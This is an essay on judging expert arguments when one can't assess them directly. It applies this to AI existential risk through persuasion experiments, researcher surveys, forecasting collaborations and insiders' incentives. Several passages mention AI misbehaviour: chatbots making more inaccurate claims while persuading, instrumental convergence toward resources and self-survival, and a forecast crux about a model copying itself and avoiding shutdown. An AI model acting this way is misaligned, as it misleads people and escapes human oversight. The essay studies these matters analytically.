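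Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing an advocate for each side, so that someone has a motive to present every piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious investigator when a question has two sides, but many questions have more. He also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. If you already know the best points on your own side, you lose no information when an opponent omits them, and a new fact on the other side should count.

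An advocate's case is also rarely worthless. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023), the blogger dkl9 argues that for many false claims, an advocate with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case. The advocate with 20 facts, for example, would fail to find ten points for a false claim about three times in four.

### Reasons that did not produce the belief

*Operative reasons* are the considerations that produced a person's belief, and they may differ from the reasons the person gives. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference in *The Bottom Line* with two people who write about which of two boxes contains a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the boxes and then writes "85%" for box B at the bottom of the page. A hired arguer writes the conclusion first and fills in the reasons above it. The inquirer's number depends on how the boxes look, while the arguer's conclusion depends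 only on which box's owner pays more.

People also leave out their real reason for a belief when they argue for it, without being paid to and without noticing. In the experiments by Claidière and colleagues, people who had accepted an answer on the experimenters' word didn't mention this when they argued for the answer. Refuting their written arguments would not have addressed their reason for believing it.

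A bad motive doesn't make an argument unsound, though. If the hired arguer points out a blue stamp on box B, and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, the stamp is evidence no matter who mentions it. But you lose the additional evidence you would normally get from the speaker's own belief.

Stated reasons can also be incomplete when the speaker is honest. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, gives the example of a skilled paediatrician who sees at a glance that a baby is ill from its skin tone, movement and eye contact. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that beginners work from explicit rules, while experts come to rely on perceptions and intuitions that are hard to put into words. If the paediatrician can tell you only that the baby "looks a bit pale", it would be a mistake to reject her verdict because her reason was weak.

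But people who overrate their own intuition also say that their skill is hard to explain. The studies of doctors' gut feelings found that the feelings added little, if anything, to the signs a doctor could write down. An expert's track record is a better test than an explanation, because it can reveal both skill that nobody can describe and unfounded confidence.

### When experts have to justify themselves to outsiders

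Nguyen also argues that demanding reasons can make an expert's decisions worse. The philosopher Onora O'Neill said in her 2002 Reith Lectures that people who must account for themselves in public tend to hide their real reasons and invent others. Nguyen builds on her point and thinks the demand can also change what experts do.

One of Nguyen's examples is the National Endowment for the Arts, which gives public money to artists in the United States. Critics in Congress once accused it of mishandling funds because the plays it supported had done badly at the box office. Officials could have defended a play as groundbreaking, but members of Congress had no way to tell a sincere artistic judgement from a favour to a friend.

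Nguyen describes three ways experts may respond to this pressure. They may choose as before and make up a reason that outsiders will accept. They may consider only options they can defend in public, such as plays likely to sell, and pick the best of those. Or they may adopt the public standard as their own and choose plays for their sales. In the last case, their stated reasons are honest and easy to check, but their decisions are worse.

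Published scores can have similar effects. For years, Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, scored them mainly on how little they spent on overheads, and this pushed charities to operate with too few staff. The US State Department judges countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions. A country that prevents trafficking by reducing poverty will have fewer people to convict, so it will look worse on this measure.

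Nguyen still sees a case for scrutinizing experts, because secrecy also protects corruption, bias and incompetence. Scrutiny is easier to justify when mistakes would do serious harm or when the experts lack part of the knowledge they need. COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts have used in sentencing, predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, and knowing about machine learning didn't make them experts on fairness.

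Most of Nguyen's evidence comes from institutions whose money or reputation depended on a published measure. It doesn't show that an engineer becomes a worse judge of bridges when a hiker asks her for a reason. The hiker can avoid most of the problem by asking what she noticed, without insisting that she decide only for reasons he can understand.

### More claims, less accuracy

Conversations with AI chatbots provide some of the best evidence on how persuasive an argument can be without being accurate, because researchers can assign the chatbot a side and then check its claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement with the position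 from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers tried eight strategies. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

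Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when the researchers told them to use facts.

| Model | Accurate claims under other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Conversations with the most persuasive combination contained about 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while those with the average combination contained about 6, 16% of them inaccurate.

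The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a side effect of producing so many claims, and participants failed to penalize the models for them.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against people. The models moved participants 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions. Some of the debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, but the models still beat them. The advantage disappeared only when the researchers made a model write at human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

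Participants were very bad at noticing errors. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt the speaker had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with feeling one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. Alexander had the same trouble with ancient history, but these participants were thousands of ordinary people discussing public policy.

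Neither study shows that people ended up further from the truth, since many political positions have no agreed right answer. Participants also heard only one side, and among those the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the models argued for whichever position they were given. Someone who knew the models could produce dozens of claims for almost any position should have been swayed by the number of claims almost as little as by the advocate's ten points.

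### How a novice can choose between two experts

If you can't judge the arguments, you may still be able to judge the people who make them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use when two experts contradict each other: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that a novice can't use any of this evidence reliably in a long-running dispute.

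Goldman accepts that novices usually can't assess an expert's premises or how well they support the conclusion. But he thinks a novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, which suggests that the first knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, since coaching can produce those. Levy replies that a well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. The 2026 experiments fit Levy's view. The elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and ordinary people arguing for the same positions moved them by 4.7, though the debaters had also done about eight hours of paid research.

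Goldman warns that counting experts can mislead, because a guru's followers may believe whatever the guru believes. On his view, another believer adds nothing if that person would have agreed with the guru regardless. David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), objects that this principle isn't true in general. As a counterexample, suppose ten patients each choose between two doctors, with a 60% chance of picking the better one, and then repeat whatever their doctor says about a new treatment. None of them has any evidence about the treatment. But if seven chose the first doctor and three chose the second, the odds that the first doctor is better are 1.5⁴, or about 5:1. The number of followers is informative because the patients chose whom to follow, provided they didn't copy each other.

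Levy adds that scientists have to depend on each other. A biologist, for example, relies on the theory of evolution without having checked all the evidence for it. People who reject mainstream climate science call the consensus groupthink, and Levy thinks it takes an expert to tell healthy reliance from unhealthy. That gives a novice reason to discount a consensus somewhat, but a novice who ignored it altogether would lose one of the few cues that anyone can look up.

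Credentials make it easy to tell a doctor from someone pretending to be one, but they are less useful in a dispute that has lasted for years, because both sides usually have some. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who supported campaigns that cast doubt on mainstream science. A novice can still ask how many people with relevant credentials are on each side, but that has the same problems as other kinds of counting.

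Knowing an expert's interests can help you even if you know nothing about the subject. Suppose a mechanic who profits from selling brake pads recommends new ones to 95% of drivers who need them and 50% of drivers who don't. If you initially think there's a 50% chance that you need new pads, a recommendation raises it only to 66%. If the mechanic says your pads are fine, you can be 91% sure of it. Interests are harder to use when both sides have something to gain. Climate sceptics point out that scientists depend on grants and want prestige. Levy thinks these pressures are weaker than those on industry-funded sceptics, but doubts that a novice could work this out.

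A track record is the most direct evidence, since a novice can sometimes see whether a prediction came true without understanding how the expert made it. But the novice has to know what counts as success. Levy points out that you can tell that your new brake pads work, but not whether you needed them. Nguyen, a rock climber, says that people who don't climb tend to be most impressed by steep overhangs and big leaps, although many of the hardest climbs are less steep and depend on small, delicate movements. On larger questions, even experts may disagree about what happened. Some researchers have linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 additional cancer deaths, while others find that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession.

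Levy concludes that people use these cues mainly to extend trust they already have. They respect credentials from institutions they trust, and people who are wrong do the same, which is a serious problem for anyone who starts out trusting the wrong sources. But long-running disputes are an unrepresentative sample of all disputes. Levy grants that a dispute tends not to last when a track record is easy to read, so the cues may have settled many questions that nobody now considers controversial.

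Nearly everyone can also check some starting points for deciding whom to trust. Nguyen describes a suggestion by the philosopher Philip Kitcher that begins with bridges. You can see that bridges stay up, so you have reason to trust the engineers who build them. The engineers rely on materials scientists, who rely on applied physicists, who rely on theoretical physicists. Each group knows enough about its neighbours' work to judge some of it, so your trust in the theoretical physicists isn't arbitrary, even though you can't follow their work at all.

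### Signs of sound reasoning that an outsider can check

You can often check parts of an argument even when you can't follow all of it. Goldman notes that an expert's case usually includes some statements from outside the specialty that a novice may be able to verify. Suppose one speaker gets 5% of such claims wrong and another gets 30% wrong, roughly the rate in the most persuasive chatbot conversations. If you look up five of these claims at random from each speaker, you have a 23% chance of catching the first in an error and an 83% chance of catching the second. This works better if you choose the claims yourself, because a speaker would direct you to the best ones. A wrong date doesn't refute a conclusion, but several errors in five claims suggest that the speaker was also careless with the claims you can't check.

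You can also check whether the speaker has answered the strongest critic's points, since speakers who choose which objections to answer can choose weak ones. Yudkowsky says that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. A commenter replied, correctly, that bad arguments against a theory don't prove it. But if motivated opponents have searched for years and found nothing better, that is evidence, just as it is when an advocate runs out of points early. This test won't help if you find each side's latest reply convincing, as Alexander did with Velikovsky.

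A speaker can also say what would change their mind. The engineer at the footbridge may not be able to teach you her load calculations, but she could say that she will withdraw her warning if the deck sags less than two centimetres under a loaded cart. You can run that test without understanding why she chose two centimetres. Her offer would mean little if she had named an impossible condition, such as the bridge lasting a thousand years. And if the deck sags by only one centimetre and she still tells people not to cross, you have learned that the load calculations were not her real reason for the warning.

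## What experts conclude about AI risk and where their reasoning diverges

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, range from near 0% to near 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who puts it below 1%. An outsider who hears only these two numbers can tell that at least one is badly wrong, but not which. Several groups have tried to get a better answer by asking many more experts.

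### What the surveys asked

The best-known survey dates from 2023, which is old for this field. The research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of them gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

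Some of the people invited thought the exercise was flawed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction, and some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk before giving a number. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered and later regretted it, because the questions included no explanation of how AI might kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation and guessed that other busy, senior people had done the same.

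Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think the risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a fair reason to ask, but the 5% still doesn't measure the risk itself. No one knows whether the missing answers would have raised or lowered the figure. The survey lost a critic when Dietterich refused to take part, but other people may have ignored the email because they had never thought about the subject.

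In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked a different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words. The team emailed the survey to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, in June and July 2024. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analysed 4,260 completed surveys. They sorted 3,718 answers to this question by hand, assigning each to up to three categories.

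| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

Low response rates could distort the 3.4% figure, but the people who worry most about extinction would still be a small minority if they were twice or half as likely to reply as everyone else. Their true share would be about 1.7% in the first case and about 6.6% in the second.

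The choice of categories matters more, because "alignment and control" covers worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, and many people think an existential catastrophe would start with a failure of this kind. Other answers mentioned superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and the disempowerment of humans (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports doing most of the sorting and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. Wider categories would also increase the other totals. For example, nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

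### A probability and a main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could see the future, and present their own result as a correction. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. That doesn't follow from the 3.4% figure alone, because someone can take a risk seriously without worrying about it most.

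Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe and a 90% chance that it will fill elections with false information. If they all name misinformation as their main worry, because it is nearly certain and has already begun, nobody will name existential catastrophe in a survey of main worries, even though the median estimate of its probability is 10%. Conversely, a researcher who puts that probability at 1% might still name existential catastrophe as the main worry because so much is at stake.

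Another answer in the London survey also makes the "normal technology" reading less certain. 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The researchers didn't define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can match humans at nearly all mental work. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

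Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", 43% agreed that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", and 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". At least about a fifth must have agreed with both of the first two statements, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%.

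One researcher could hold all of these views, even though they look contradictory as headlines. She might put the chance of extinction at 5%, think her colleagues should be concerned about it, think newspapers exaggerate it, expect AI to do more good than harm, and worry most about fraud. An outsider can learn from the surveys that more than a few eccentrics are concerned about extinction, but that few researchers rank it as their greatest worry. Combining the answers won't produce a reliable probability, because the thousands of respondents read the same papers and so their answers aren't independent.

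### Unfamiliar with the argument, or unpersuaded by it?

Field also tested whether respondents knew the ideas behind the concern. One is *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23).

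A similar pattern appeared with *scalable oversight*, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That would matter to an outsider, because the opinion of someone who hasn't heard the main argument is little evidence of whether it works. But the correlation between familiarity and answers is weak, with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI are more likely to read about AI safety, take jobs in it and learn its vocabulary.

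The sample makes this second explanation hard to dismiss. Safety researchers were only 9% of respondents, and most came from a single fellowship in AI safety. On a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. If the safety researchers were also one and a half standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, the correlation would be about −0.18 even if familiarity made no difference among the other 91%.

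An experiment can separate learning from selection by randomly assigning what people read. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. The warnings included a passage by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and only 87 people completed the second rating. A few minutes of reading may be too little to change a long-held view, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from longer study.

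### Where the arguments split

If you know why LeCun and Yampolskiy hold their views, you can ask a more useful question than which of them to trust. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares their reasoning using interviews each gave on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun argues that new threats have always led to countermeasures. He says that if an AI system tries to manipulate you, your own AI assistant will block it, much as a spam filter does. He also argues that advances will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

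Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more while modifying itself. You can fix most software after a mistake, but not if the mistake causes extinction.

Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage if one went wrong, and whether the history of countermeasures is relevant to disasters nobody recovers from. You can look for evidence on each of these questions, which you can't do if you have only their estimates of 99% and below 1%.

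Koçak and colleagues used language models to do this for the whole podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models separately broke each guest's remarks about AI risk into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. They also added premises that the speaker hadn't stated but the argument needed.

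The guests had reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs of opposed arguments. In 7,526 of these (82%), the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other. The models then searched each pair for *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

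| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% |
| Current fact | 39% | 19% |
| Value | 17% | 11% |

The guests cited facts more than anything else, but they disagreed mostly about what AI will do and about cause and effect. The most common pessimistic story was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, or that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave living things. Field found a similar division between researchers who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see future AI as an agent with its own aims.

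The number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one pessimistic argument can appear in up to 87 of them. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics, and the differences in the table remained. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. That supports the models' extraction of the arguments, but sorting disagreements into types and deciding which are roots takes further judgement.

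A podcast about science and technology might also attract guests who don't talk about values. Koçak and colleagues point out, however, that their method recovers unstated values and found value disputes elsewhere. About a third of guests' disagreements about AI companions concerned values, such as whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person. Still, the study covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be the ones that convinced them.

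### Eight weeks of argument

If the experts mainly disagree about forecasts and causes, hearing each other out might bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

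Eleven people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics took part. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered extinction and any collapse that kept the world population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The participants then spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

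| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

The simplest explanation Rosenberg and colleagues considered was that the groups didn't understand each other, but each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. This is evidence that unfamiliarity wasn't the main source of disagreement among these people. It could still matter elsewhere, because the researchers had picked sceptics whose estimates stayed below 1% in an earlier tournament that also included debate, so the group was unlikely to include people whom the arguments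 could easily persuade.

The two sides might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. If so, their estimates should move closer as events unfold. Participants looked for *cruxes*, short-term questions whose answers would, on average, change each side's estimate the most. One of the best cruxes for narrowing the gap was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a typical pair's gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

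That figure averages both answers, weighted by how likely each is, so it hides how strongly some people would react. If METR did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But a consistent sceptic who is now at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later being at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So the 5% partly reflects how low the sceptics started, as well as how little anyone can learn by 2030 about the rest of the century.

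The groups were closer about the distant future. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would exceed human mental performance at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe drop in well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly AI would bring these changes, along with how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

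Their general assumptions also differed. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, and eight weeks of debate about AI can't settle which one fits.

Each side's most informative short-term question was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the typical superforecaster's estimate of extinction would rise to 5% or more, which would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%.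 Rosenberg and colleagues think these questions were informative most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. If so, even people who had spent weeks on the arguments expected to learn something from the conclusions of people they trusted.

### The forecasts in 2026

Most of the collaboration's short-term questions, including the one about METR, run until 2030, but AI has advanced faster than many forecasters expected. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the next 18 months and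 found that both groups had underestimated progress, superforecasters more than AI experts.

This counts against sceptics who relied on slow progress, but less against those who thought that killing everyone would be hard or that society would respond in time. The participants didn't consider most questions about AI's abilities strong cruxes. One such question was about forecasting, and Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But in 2023 the median concerned participant said they would put the risk at 26% if the answer to the collaboration's forecasting question turned out to be yes, and the median sceptic said 0.2%.

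The largest gap in the short-term forecasts was about regulation. Concerned participants thought it 80% likely that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, while sceptics thought it 10% likely. Yet the median person on each side said knowing the outcome wouldn't change their estimate of existential risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic in June 2026. But that order came after the models' release and did not require testing.

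The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap. Events over those nine months seem to have narrowed the groups' differences more than debate did in 2023, though the panelists were judging AI's impact rather than its danger.

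In May and June 2026, the panel answered questions about AI causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, a lower bar than existential catastrophe. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI improves before 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

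In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These figures do not update the 20% and 0.12%, because they come from different people and concern a different outcome. Estimates depend heavily on which outcome people are asked about. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe but only a 3% chance of extinction from AI.

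Superforecasters considered at least one kind of harm more likely than experts did. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public.

The wording of the panel's questions has also caused trouble. One question asked panelists to predict what other panelists would later decide, rather than what they themselves expected to happen. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* showed how this could mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute has revised its report, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

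### Whether the probabilities should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that nobody should base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to estimate a risk. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but nothing in history is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and they think a number based on it gives a false impression of precision.

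They add that a good record on other questions doesn't help much here, because forecasting contests barely penalize exaggerating tiny risks. Suppose something happens once in 10,000 cases. Under squared error, a common way of scoring forecasts, someone who always says 1% does only about 0.0001 points worse per question than someone who gives the right figure. Someone who says 60% when the right figure is 50% loses 0.01, a hundred times as much. A superforecaster could therefore overestimate rare disasters a hundredfold and still win prizes.

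Waiting won't settle the matter either. The sceptics put the probability that humanity reaches 2100 without an existential catastrophe at 99.88%, and the concerned group puts it at 80%. If no catastrophe occurs by then, the likelihood ratio will favour the sceptics by about 1.25, so someone who started out equally confident in both groups would be only 56% confident in the sceptics.

This argument is convincing against anyone who treats 5% or 20% as a measurement, but less so against using the estimates to make decisions. Governments have to decide what to do about AI anyway, and a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were too small to justify action. Refusing to state a probability makes that assumption harder to criticise. If the estimates are unreliable, that applies to the sceptics' 0.12% as much as to the concerned group's 20%.

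Some decisions are also the same across a wide range of risk estimates. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 0.001% of what a catastrophe would destroy. The measure is worth taking if the risk is above 0.01%, and both groups' medians are well above that. If it cost 0.1% instead, the risk would have to be above 1%, so the groups would disagree. One participant in the 2023 collaboration considered both a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity "too damn high", and so thought the policy response should be the same for either.

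Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, and recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. This approach justifies better computer security, for example, but it can't settle whether to pause AI development, because a pause has large downsides and the right choice depends on whose estimate is closer to the truth.

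## How far to defer on AI risk, and what insiders' behaviour shows

Whether to pause AI depends on whose estimate of the risk is closer to the truth, and watching the people who build it is a limited way to find out. Staying at an AI company shows only that someone's estimate of the risk is below the level at which they would quit, and people have many reasons to stay that have little to do with how dangerous they think AI is. The fact that some of them say AI could kill everyone and carry on building it is therefore weak evidence that they are insincere, though many outsiders take it as a sign of this.

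### Why a worried researcher might keep building

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies off the record. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she asks them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs. Almost all had no idea, and they didn't expect many jobs to be left. Some researchers also think AI might kill everyone. The table lists the motives Sun describes and two other common ones, believing the risk is low and hoping to make AI safer from the inside.

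| Why the researcher stays | What this implies about their estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| Thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely | It is low |
| Hopes to make AI safer from the inside | It may well be high |
| Thinks others would build AI anyway | It could be anything |
| Wants to get rich before AI creates a "permanent underclass" | It is probably not near 100% |
| Wants the status of building something disruptive | It could be almost anything |
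| Doesn't mind if AI replaces humans | It could be very high |

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe and Victor thinks there is a 1% chance. Both believe that their company would replace them within a month if they resigned. A researcher who cares about the risk should leave if

(risk if they stay − risk if they leave) × harm > what they give up by leaving.

The difference in brackets is about zero for both Nadia and Victor, so both stay, although her estimate of the risk is 30 times his. If Nadia works on safety and thinks the risk would rise slightly without her, her high estimate is a reason to stay.

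Leaving a company is usually stronger evidence of a researcher's views on AI risk than staying. Suppose 30% of a company's researchers put the risk above 10%, and 20% of these leave in a given year, compared with 5% of the others. Learning that a researcher stayed lowers the chance that they are in the worried group from 30% to 27%, while learning that they left raises it to 63%.

You can't tell from Sun's interviews how common each motive is. She spoke to friends, acquaintances and strangers rather than a random sample, and nobody else can check what they told her. But people may be franker off the record. One influential person told her he was worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after AI surpassed them. He probably wouldn't have said this under his own name. Sun doesn't think most people at the companies share his view.

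Sun also reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. If so, people there have a reason to sound less worried than they are, which makes an insider's reassurance weaker evidence than it seems and an insider's warning stronger. She thinks technical safety research suffers less from the stigma, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have spoken out.

### Giving up money, signing a letter and calling for a pause

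Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which put about $2 million of equity at risk, according to Time. He estimated that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly.

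Kokotajlo may not have lost the money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI told former employees in May 2024 that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, anyone's vested equity. But he expected to lose it when he made his choice, and that expectation matters for judging his sincerity. Someone who privately thought OpenAI was behaving well would hardly risk most of his family's wealth for the right to say otherwise.

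His refusal is better evidence about OpenAI than about AI. He had spent two years watching how the company worked, which outsiders could not do. He relied largely on arguments that anyone can read to judge whether AI could cause human extinction. He might also have refused whether he thought the risk was 10% or 70%.

Until OpenAI released former employees from these agreements, you could also infer very little from how few of them complained. Someone who shared Kokotajlo's worries but signed to protect their savings would have said nothing in public, and so would someone who had no worries.

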